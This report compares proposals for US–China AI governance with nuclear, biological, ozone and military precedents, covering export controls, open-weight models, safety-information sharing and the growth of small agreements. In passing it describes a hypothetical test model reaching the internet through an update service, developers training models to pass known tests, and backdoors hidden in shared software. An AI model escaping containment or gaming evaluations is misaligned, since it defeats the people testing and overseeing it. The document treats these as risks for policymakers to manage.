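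In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by agreeing on common conditions for sales. Their group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has no treaty and no inspectors. Its 48 member governments, which include China and Russia, decide by consensus and apply the rules through their own export laws.

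In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that most customers without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The group could make such a strong demand without a treaty because customers had few other places to buy a reactor. But politics has weakened the rule. In 2008 the members exempted India after the United States lobbied for it. China kept building reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full inspections, and argued that the deal predated China's entry to the group in 2004.

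Advanced AI chips also come from a few suppliers. American firms design most of them, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and Dutch and Japanese companies make essential equipment. Their governments could allow sales only to data centres that secure model weights and can halt a system. China would probably object, as it does to existing American export controls. The nuclear rules were easier to establish because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from building bombs. A chip rule might therefore work best for sales to third countries, with China taking part as a supplier.

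### Certifying whole countries

Robert Trager and colleagues combined several of these methods in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of individual companies, by checking whether each country's laws and regulator met agreed minimum standards. Member states would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries the chips and other inputs needed to build AI.

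Certification leaves each government in charge of its own companies, and the trade ban gives governments outside the system a reason to join. The ban would also discourage developers from moving to countries with weaker rules, because they would lose most of their customers.

The ban would be difficult to enforce because a customs officer cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car part or write the software inside it. The ban would also be very expensive if the uncertified country were China or the United States, and governments that rely on trade with either might certify it regardless. Certification could help stop unsafe development from spreading once both countries had accepted the standards, but it is unlikely to force them to accept.

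### Whether the least willing state sets the level

If every government has to agree, the one that wants the weakest rule has the most influence. American state laws have followed this pattern even though no state has a veto. CSIS found that bills lost their most controversial provisions as they advanced, and that New York and Massachusetts moved towards California's lighter version after it appeared. CSIS called the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator". The nuclear safety amendment of 2015 failed in much the same way.

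A weak minimum can still change what companies do. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in which only three of seven leading companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A rule requiring such tests would have affected the other four. A minimum should be compared with what the least careful company does now, since the most careful ones may already exceed any likely standard.

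States can also go beyond a minimum, as Illinois did when it required independent audits after California and New York had dropped them. The greater risk is that companies use a weak international standard to argue against stricter national laws, as American companies could do with a federal law that overrides state laws. An agreement could reduce this risk by stating that every party may impose tougher rules and by setting a date to review the minimum.

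### Models that anyone can download

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) suggests that states enforce basic safety rules by controlling APIs, the connections through which other software uses a model. This could work for models that stay on a company's computers. But once a company publishes a model's weights, people who download them can run the model without the company's API, and the company can no longer protect the weights or halt those copies.

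Developers still need a safety plan and tests before they release a model, and these matter more because the company cannot undo a mistake. Testers should assume that users will remove the safeguards, and should retrain a copy of the model to be as harmful as possible before the original is published. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and found that the resulting models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, about the subject. But the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a question.

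Size thresholds can exempt downloadable models from even these tests. Researchers often estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of weights a model uses per token and the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion weights per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is roughly a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's, yet the model came close to the best American models of its time. The EU can apply its strictest rules to a smaller model it judges dangerous enough, but California's legislators dropped a weaker version of this power. Cantwell's framework calls for special standards for open models but does not yet define them.

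An agreement that exempted open models would cover most leading American models and few Chinese ones, so the United States would have little reason to sign it. One that banned them would be unacceptable to China and to many American companies that use them. The remaining option is to require the same tests for every capable model and to allow open release only if the model is safe enough without its safeguards. China would then have to accept that some of its companies' best models might fail.

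## What safety information can rival states share?

Rival states can fairly easily share general safety information, such as how they define an incident or score a test, because it reveals little about any particular model. They have strong reasons to withhold model weights and details of unpatched software flaws, which the other side could use at once. For most other information, the risk depends on how much detail the sender includes and how long it waits before sharing. An incident notice is urgent, but officials usually have time to decide what to leave out of a routine exchange.

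### What each kind of information gives away

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed that the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, ask two questions before sharing information. The first is whether the information includes a company's secrets. The second is whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. Under this proposal, the institutes would withhold the information if either answer is yes, share it by default if both are no, and decide case by case if an answer is unclear.

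Thurnherr was writing about sharing information with friendly governments, where the main danger is a leak. A rival receives the information directly, so the sender has to assume the rival will use it. The table applies the same concerns to rivals.

| Information | Benefit to the receiver | Risk to the sender | A safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident summaries | Its developers can look for the same fault | Embarrassment, and clues to a company's weak points | An account without names, sent after the repair |
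| Testing methods | Better tests, and results that both sides can compare | The receiver learns how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities | Procedures and scoring rules, with invented sample questions |
| Test results | A warning of what AI can now do | The receiver learns how advanced the sender's models are | Whether a released model passed an agreed threshold |
| Software vulnerabilities | It can repair its own computers | It can attack computers that still have the flaw | A notice once a repair is available |
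| Safety techniques | Fewer accidents with its own models | Its models may also become more useful | Published research that it can apply to its own models |
| Details of models | A much better understanding of the danger | It can copy the model | Answers to specific questions, or tests in a sealed facility |

A good incident summary explains what the system did, which safeguard failed and how engineers fixed it. A government could report, for example, that a model under test reached the internet through a service for installing software updates. Other developers could then check for the same weakness without knowing whose model it was. But removing the company's name gives limited protection, because each country has only a few frontier developers. Thurnherr would freely share definitions of what counts as an incident but withhold detailed reports of cyberattacks on these companies, because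 those reports could help someone steal a model.

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed and interviewed experts and found that incident reporting and shared lists of risks were among the most feasible kinds of cooperation. Its main case study was Latin America, so it is only weak evidence about the United States and China.

Testing methods can be dangerous to share, because a test of whether a model can help make a weapon may need questions and answers about making one. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends describing how testers built and checked such a set of questions, perhaps with invented examples, while keeping the real ones private. Keeping them private also protects the test, because developers often train models on text from the internet. If the questions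 appear there, a later model may score well only because it has seen the answers.

Test results need a margin of error to be useful. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. If an American laboratory reported a score of 83 for its model and a Chinese laboratory reported 87 for its own, the difference could easily be due to chance. The laboratories would also have to say which version of the model they tested and with what settings.

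Deciding when to share test results is harder. Thurnherr considers them much more sensitive before a model's release than afterwards, because competitors could learn what is coming. But a warning is also most valuable before release, since a rival government can often test a public model without help.

Governments also have a motive to keep software vulnerabilities secret, because their own spies may want to use them. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule was helping Chinese state hackers. American agencies have a procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying. The safest course is to tell the software's maker first and the rival government when a repair is ready. Both countries use much of the same software, so both would benefit. But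 a repair would not reach downloaded copies of an open model.

Sharing details of models carries the greatest risk. Even a rival that could only put questions to an unreleased model could use the answers to train a cheaper imitation. In a memorandum described by Fudan University, the White House accuses groups mainly in China of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale". A sealed facility could run one side's test on the other side's model and release only an agreed score. It would have to protect both sides' secrets, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues, and current methods are particularly weak at protecting the tester's. If the model's owner saw the test questions, it could prepare the model for them.

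### A study of cooperation between rivals

The most detailed study of this problem is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The 22 authors, who include Thurnherr and Yoshua Bengio, chose four areas of technical work in which states already cooperate or experts have urged them to. They then judged how far cooperation in each area would create four risks:

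- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival's AI programme more than one's own.
- It could expose other national secrets, such as weak points in the computer networks that a cyberattack test imitates.
- It could give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a secret entrance, or backdoor, in shared software.

The authors relied on reasoning and past examples. They ran no experiment and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation.

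They found verification research and writing shared protocols to be the less challenging areas. Verification checks a claim, such as how much computing power a company says it used to train a model. It usually reveals less than an open-ended investigation, and knowing how to check the figure does not help anyone build a better model. Protocols are written procedures, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents. They mostly record what both sides already know, so neither has to disclose much.

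Shared infrastructure and evaluation methods looked riskier. A computing centre built for safety research could also be used to train dangerous models. Some evaluation methods are designed to get the best possible performance from a model, and these can also improve ordinary products. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their reasoning models.

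Each area has exceptions. General software for running tests reveals little, and governments could compare tests for bias without sharing military secrets. But a rival that helped design a verification device might hide a fault that let it cheat. One suggestion is to publish such designs and pay outsiders to find flaws in them.

Verification's high ranking applies to research on methods, not to inspections of a rival's data centres, which would be among the most intrusive forms of cooperation. Scientists can do this research together on ordinary equipment long before any inspector visits a real site. Joint work could also give both governments more confidence in the resulting methods. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on their size.

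Protocols are safe to share largely because each government learns little from them that it did not already know. Exchanging only protocols could make tests easier to compare, but it would probably not reveal a new danger. To learn about one, a government would need some of the other side's test results or incident reports, which are riskier to share.

The study also barely covers safety techniques as a separate category, although it warns that some make models more capable. For example, developers use human ratings of a model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests, and the same training makes it better at following instructions. A government that shared such a method might make a rival's model less dangerous but also easier to sell. Techniques for monitoring a model's behaviour would probably involve less of this trade-off.

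### What the safety institutes exchange

The main official network for sharing testing methods does not include China. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members said the change reflected their focus on the science of testing.

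In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a deliberately modest test, the first joint one by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download from Meta, on public sets of questions on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Because the model and the questions were public, no company had to reveal a secret. According to the network, the experts met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, so they could see how their methods affected the results.

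The second test, described in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. The third, described in the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), covered AI agents and the risks of leaked information, fraud and cyberattacks. Even among friendly countries, not every institute joins every test. The United States remains a member of the network, but the published lists of participants in these two tests do not include it.

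The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to choose a test, get a model to perform at its best and find scoring errors. It covers tests that a computer can mark, but leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, most problems specific to testing agents, and studies of whether a model helps people more than an internet search would. These are among the most important questions about misuse. The members plan to address agents next.

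Because the guide is public, Chinese testers can use it too, but China lacks the regular contact between members' staff and any results that members share privately. ISED separates information for the public, for trusted bodies and for a model's developer, and names the network's members among the bodies that could receive details of how testers defeated safeguards. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, similarly divides biological test information into public, trusted-expert and private tiers. Under either scheme, a Chinese government tester would probably receive only the public version.

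### Unofficial meetings of scientists

Chinese and American scientists have closer contact than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that from 2017 until at least 2022, Chinese researchers were the most frequent foreign co-authors of American papers on AI safety, although most of those papers had no foreign author.

Scientists also meet at events such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a September 2024 meeting in Venice, Chinese and Western researchers recommended more work on verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite that meeting as evidence of interest in the subject. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which helps organise the dialogues, so the study and the meeting are not entirely independent support for the idea.

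At an unofficial meeting, a scientist can suggest a test or admit a weakness in a method without committing a government to anything. But academics usually can't see a company's unreleased models or a government's classified results, so these meetings are better suited to working out methods than to revealing what a particular laboratory has found.

### What the US-China exchange could add

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November 2026 could give China some of the contact that the network's members already have with each other. American and Chinese government testers could ask each other about published methods and discuss problems that they would not put in a public guide. Bessent has so far spoken about methods, and it is unclear whether either side would share results.

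The exchange may have begun with a narrower purpose. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent told CNBC that the countries would set up a protocol on "best practices" to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Fudan University interpreted this as a way to focus on a threat both governments could agree on, instead of their military rivalry. To keep models from such groups, the governments would need to compare how well safeguards withstand misuse, as well as how capable the models are.

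Bessent also said that the United States would put American "best practices" and "values" into AI models and spread them around the world. If Chinese officials think the exchange is meant to do this, they may treat it as a contest over whose rules prevail. They would have more reason to take part if the agenda also included China's testing methods.

As a practical first step based on the network's 2024 test, American and Chinese testers could each run the same harmless questions on two open models, one American and one Chinese, then compare their scores and settings. If their results differed, they could look for the cause without exposing a secret model. They could later agree on what a biological or cyber test should measure while keeping the questions private.

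Sharing testing methods could also help developers cheat. A company that knew exactly how a foreign government tested models could train a model to pass without making it safer. Each government would therefore need to keep some tests secret, even if it shared the principles behind them.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from detonating the weapon. It let the Soviet Union learn about them. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, and Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared their basic designs. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that killed millions of Americans, so better Soviet locks would make the United States safer. The early locks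 were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

American officials later became more cautious. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided against sharing the technology with China in the early 1990s, partly because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered offering the locks to Pakistan but concluded that the law did not allow it, and gave Pakistan other security equipment, including night-vision goggles. Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a secret switch for disabling their weapons.

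This history favours sharing AI safety ideas that a rival can use without learning how the sender's best models work. A government could explain how its companies halt a runaway agent, for instance, without describing the agent's training. It should also share early, since later versions of a safeguard may be more closely tied to a secret system. Such ties are a particular problem for AI because developers often build safety into a model's training, whereas the early locks were largely separate from the weapon's explosive design.

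Pakistan's suspicion suggests that the receiver should be able to build the safeguard itself. Chinese and American developers would both be unlikely to install a sealed monitoring program from the other country. Published code that both sides could inspect would be easier to accept, though a skilled programmer can still hide a flaw in it.

Locks on nuclear weapons could also make leaders more willing to keep the weapons ready for use, because an accident seemed less likely. Making a rival's AI safer could similarly encourage the rival to use it in more dangerous settings. A state sharing safety information would have to decide whether the reduction in accidents outweighed that risk.

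### Yearly reports on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and possession of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce doubts about each other's activities. The reports, due by 15 April, now cover research laboratories and defence programmes, disease outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories, according to the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).

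*BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, finds that fewer than half of the exchange's members reported in any year before 2021. The duty to report is not legally binding. The number of members reporting rose to a record 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had reported that year. Only 67 had met the April deadline, though that was up from 39 in 2020.

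Help with the paperwork may explain part of the increase. *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025) records the support unit's chief as saying that the unit had held 55 training events since 2022, and that the number of members that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. Some officials still had no legal power to demand the necessary facts from other parts of their government. AI officials would face the same obstacle if companies had no duty to report to them.

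More reports do not necessarily make governments better informed. No international body analyses them, and in 2025 about 65 per cent were open only to other members. In a survey of around 60 national officials, 29 per cent said they never looked at other countries' reports and another 30 per cent hardly ever did. Only 7 per cent read them regularly. The respondents had attended a workshop on the convention, so officials elsewhere may pay even less attention. Most respondents (77 per cent) thought discussing the reports together would be useful.

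The convention's greatest failure was the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded the programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian medical work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When the yearly exchange began in 1987, the Soviet Union took part but did not admit to the programme. A senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed much of it, and Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

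The exchange was not meant to catch such a violation. The support unit's chief called the reports "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". A government can use them to explain a harmless laboratory that looks suspicious or to make a weapons laboratory look legitimate. Readers who want to believe a report may also stop looking for other evidence.

An AI exchange between the United States and China would have only two participants, so missing reports would be obvious. The greater risks are that nobody studies the reports and that the reports omit the most dangerous work. Each government could reduce the first risk by requiring its technical staff to read the other's reports and send questions before a regular meeting. The two sides would also have to update the reporting forms often. The forms used under the Biological Weapons Convention have changed little since 1991, but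 an AI form could be out of date within a year.

To reduce the second risk, the governments could begin with claims that the other side can check. If China reported how it had tested a downloadable model, American testers could repeat the test on their own computers, and Chinese testers could do the same with a downloadable American model. Neither government could check a report about a secret model this way, so neither should relax its precautions because of such a report.

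## Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

Some small agreements have grown into much stronger ones, while others have stayed small for decades. Agreements have usually grown when relations between the governments improved or new evidence changed the governments' interests. The small agreement then helped by giving negotiators a forum, a draft or experience to work from. The 1963 treaty that banned most kinds of nuclear test is the hardest case to judge, and people cite it both as evidence that small agreements lead to larger ones and as evidence that they don't.

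### Stepping stone or safety valve

Supporters of narrow agreements expect them to lead to larger ones, because officials who exchange notices learn how the other side works, and they already have contacts, definitions and regular meetings when their leaders want something more ambitious. Critics expect small agreements to reduce the pressure for larger ones, because a modest success makes people feel safer, campaigners lose public attention, and leaders can point to what they have already signed. Both effects can occur at once.

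A larger agreement that follows a small one is poor evidence for the stepping-stone hypothesis, because better relations may have produced both. The evidence is stronger if the later negotiators used something the first agreement created, or if the first agreement kept working when relations were bad. The safety-valve hypothesis predicts that support for a larger agreement will fall soon after the small one, and that governments will then reject proposals they used to consider.

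The ideal test would compare two similar pairs of rivals, where only one pair had signed a small agreement. There are no such pairs in the historical record, so individual cases can make one hypothesis more plausible but cannot prove it.

### How talks on a full test ban failed

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to assess whether governments could monitor a test ban. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the scientists concluded 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a permanent ban.

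Underground tests were the main obstacle. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive material that other countries can collect from the air, but an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it typically demanded 20 visits a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unexplained tremors. The Soviet Union usually offered three.

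The number of visits mattered because it affected the chance of catching a secret test. Twenty visits would have covered a fifth of the tremors, so there were about 100 tremors a year. If five of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would have given them a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site. The chance would have been 31 per cent with seven visits and 14 per cent with three. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

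The two sides came close to agreeing on how many inspections to allow. In December 1962 Khrushchev told Kennedy he would accept the two to four that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven (TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*), and Burr and Montford found that Kennedy would have considered six or even five.

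Khrushchev would not compromise. He said inspectors would be spies, and later wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. When the negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963, he refused to allow any inspections.

The negotiators turned to a more limited draft that the United States and Britain had proposed in August 1962. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, so inspectors were no longer needed on Soviet soil, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The negotiators finished in ten days, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It took effect on 10 October.

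### What happened to testing

The table counts nuclear explosions by the three original parties, excluding the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*.

| Country | Above ground or under water, to the end of 1963 | Underground, to the end of 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
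|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 22 |
| Total | 455 | 136 | 1,199 |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, exploded no nuclear devices above ground or under water after that year. France and China did not sign the treaty and carried out 69 more atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980. Even so, the treaty ended most of the fallout.

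The treaty did not slow the development of weapons. The three countries averaged about 31 explosions a year up to 1963 and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992. Defenders of the treaty can point out that the earlier average includes years with few or no tests, and that the same countries set off 177 in 1962, but that year was exceptional because both superpowers were catching up after a pause of almost three years.

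### Why both sides cite the test ban

People who think the Limited Test Ban Treaty relieved pressure for a full ban can point to how quickly the public lost interest. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, reports that 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did by 1965. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but it disbanded after only 25 came in spring 1964. Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, conclude that the treaty reduced the pressure for a full ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race.

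The treaty was probably only one reason for this decline. In January 1964, Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attributed it to the treaty, the end of the Cuban crisis and better relations with the Soviet Union. The Vietnam War soon gave peace activists a more urgent cause.

The concessions Kennedy made to get military support are firmer evidence of harm. Kimball and Boese describe how he won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. These promises gave powerful institutions a continuing interest in the tests that a full ban would have stopped.

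The historian Lawrence Wittner accepts that public pressure fell but calls the treaty a turning point. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, he argues that it proved arms control was feasible and opened the way for later treaties. The superpowers did agree in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and they completed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. However, American officials had begun exploring both ideas before the 1963 treaty was signed, so these agreements may have had the same causes as the test ban.

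Burr and Montford trace the breakthrough of 1963 to secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. Relations had therefore begun to improve before the treaty. The new hotline opened only after the treaty was signed, so its use cannot have built the trust needed to reach the agreement.

The full ban took another 33 years. In 1988 six countries proposed amending the 1963 treaty to cover underground tests. But any amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The United States and Britain opposed this one at a conference in 1991. Serious negotiations on a new treaty began in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing.

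The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it takes effect only if 44 named countries ratify it. The October 2025 edition of the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists nine that had not ratified it or had withdrawn their ratification. They include the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still helped to discourage testing. Between 1999 and October 2025, only North Korea announced nuclear tests, six in all.

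Talks on a full test ban had already failed by the summer of 1963, so the likely alternative to the limited treaty was more fallout rather than a full ban. The argument that the treaty delayed a full ban by relieving public pressure is stronger for the years that followed, when the public had lost interest and governments had little reason to return to the problem of inspections.

Western governments also feared that a treaty without strict controls would set a bad precedent for later agreements (ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty LTBT* (2016)). That fear proved exaggerated, since by the late 1980s the Soviet Union was accepting much more intrusive inspections than those it had refused in 1963.

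### From Helsinki to Stockholm

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, Canada and nearly all European states agreed to announce their largest military manoeuvres in Europe, to reassure neighbours that an exercise was not the start of an invasion. A later negotiation in Stockholm grew out of this very modest agreement. There, the Soviet Union made one of its first concessions on inspections, and in 1986 the same 35 states adopted much stronger rules.

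| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that states must announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | Invitations are voluntary | Compulsory from 17,000 troops in most cases |
| Inspections | None | On demand; each state must accept up to three a year |

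The Helsinki agreement contributed to this result. It provided for follow-up meetings, and the one in Madrid, which ended in 1983, set up the Stockholm conference. Officers also had ten years to learn what a useful notice contained. American officials complained, for example, that the Soviet Union had announced a very large exercise in 1981 without saying how many troops would take part. The meetings survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland, so they did not depend entirely on good relations.

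But the Soviet Union resisted inspections until August 1986, more than a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. Soviet negotiators soon accepted inspections elsewhere too, including in the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. A new Soviet policy therefore explains the decision to accept inspections better than habits formed since Helsinki. The Helsinki agreement probably affected where and how quickly the new policy produced results, because negotiators were already discussing detailed proposals at a conference.

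### From Vienna to Montreal

In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, states promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They did not limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and aerosol cans that scientists suspected of destroying ozone. The United States and several allies wanted to limit CFCs, but could not agree with the European Community on how to do so.

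Despite the disagreement, negotiators at the same conference resolved to keep working on a protocol, an additional treaty with more specific duties, and to complete it by 1987 if possible. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. States signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 1990 the parties decided to eliminate the main CFCs.

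The Vienna Convention is probably the best example of a small agreement leading to a larger one, because it provided a timetable and a legal framework for the Montreal Protocol. Other conditions were also unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began to support international limits in 1986 as it worked on substitutes. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole might have led to a treaty even without the Vienna Convention, though perhaps not as quickly.

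Climate negotiators used the same design with much less success. Countries adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992 and have held a conference nearly every year since 1995. Yet Sabel and Victor note that before the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries had gone 18 years without a major new agreement. Regular meetings were not enough because reducing carbon emissions affects almost every industry, whereas replacing CFCs affected only a few.

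### US-China maritime talks

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular talks but contained no rules for ships or aircraft. The two militaries first agreed on detailed rules of behaviour in 2014, 16 years later, in a memorandum that is not legally binding.

Dangerous encounters continued. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. The maritime talks that China suspended in 2022 did not resume until April 2024.

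The talks stagnated mainly because the United States wanted them to make its surveillance patrols near China safer, while China wanted them to end the patrols. American and Soviet naval officers had an easier task in 1972 because both navies intended to keep operating near each other and wanted fewer collisions.

The maritime talks also do little to support the safety-valve hypothesis, because no strong campaign for a larger agreement existed for them to weaken. A small agreement can fail to make much difference.

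### What made some agreements grow

Scheduling a next step seems to help small agreements lead to larger ones. The states at Vienna set a target date for a protocol, and the Helsinki agreement led to a series of review meetings. The 1963 test ban included an end to all nuclear tests as a goal in its preamble, but it set no date for further talks and created no organisation to pursue them. Scheduling is not always enough, since annual climate conferences produced little while governments disagreed about who should bear the cost.

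The growth of an agreement also depended on whether both sides could gain from the next step. By the late 1980s CFC producers could expect to sell substitutes, and Gorbachev could use inspections to reassure the West while he reduced Soviet forces. China had no comparable reason to make American patrols safer.

Better relations help to explain both the test ban and the Stockholm agreement. They explain the ozone agreements less well, because the main disagreements were between friendly governments. Trump and Xi agreed on the US-China incident channel during a friendly period, so if they sign a broader AI agreement in 2027, their improved relations may explain it better than the channel does. The case that the channel helped would be more convincing if officials kept using it to exchange warnings during a serious dispute over Taiwan or chips, or if the negotiators of the broader agreement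 reused a definition of an AI incident that the channel's staff had already tested.

### A framework convention for AI

A framework convention is a treaty designed as a stepping stone to further agreements. States first agree on aims, general duties and a body to host further negotiations, and leave the details to later protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, considers this design for AI and compares it with separate treaties on individual problems.

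Supporters of starting with a broad agreement see two main advantages. It could keep the United States and its allies in the same legal system as China and developing countries, instead of leaving each group to write its own rules. States could also postpone technical details until they understood the technology better, which would reduce the risk of locking a bad rule into a treaty that is hard to amend.

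The disadvantage of starting with small agreements is delay. According to Villalobos and Maas, the first protocol to the climate convention took effect 11 years after the convention itself, and the gap for the biodiversity convention was ten years. The Montreal Protocol was an exception, taking effect within four months of the Vienna Convention. Villalobos and Maas doubt that the world has time to begin with general promises about AI. Governments may also treat a vague first duty as all that anyone can expect of them.

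They therefore recommend a hybrid convention, with firm duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. It would list the protocols that states must negotiate, possibly with deadlines. It could also make access to other members' markets depend on meeting safety standards, giving states a commercial reason to comply.

The deadlines are the most useful part of this plan, given what happened with ozone. But a deadline only obliges states to negotiate, and they may still fail to agree. Some of the proposed firm duties also look unrealistic in 2026. For example, Villalobos and Maas suggest that states could ban highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. But AI companies are competing to build agents that can plan and complete long tasks, and the US government opposes even much weaker international rules.

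The United States and China could use the same design on a smaller scale. Their agreement on the incident channel could have one annex on which incidents to report and another on tests for dangerous capabilities, with a date for finishing each. The September texts set no date for any further agreement. Adding dates would be a small change, and if a deadline were missed, other governments and the public would at least know that the talks had stalled.

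### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that gradual diplomacy will produce binding rules, because the United States and China have too much to gain from competition. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, which the London think tank Chatham House published in March 2026, argues that a serious AI crisis could briefly change that calculation. It recommends that governments prepare texts, experts and lines of communication in advance.

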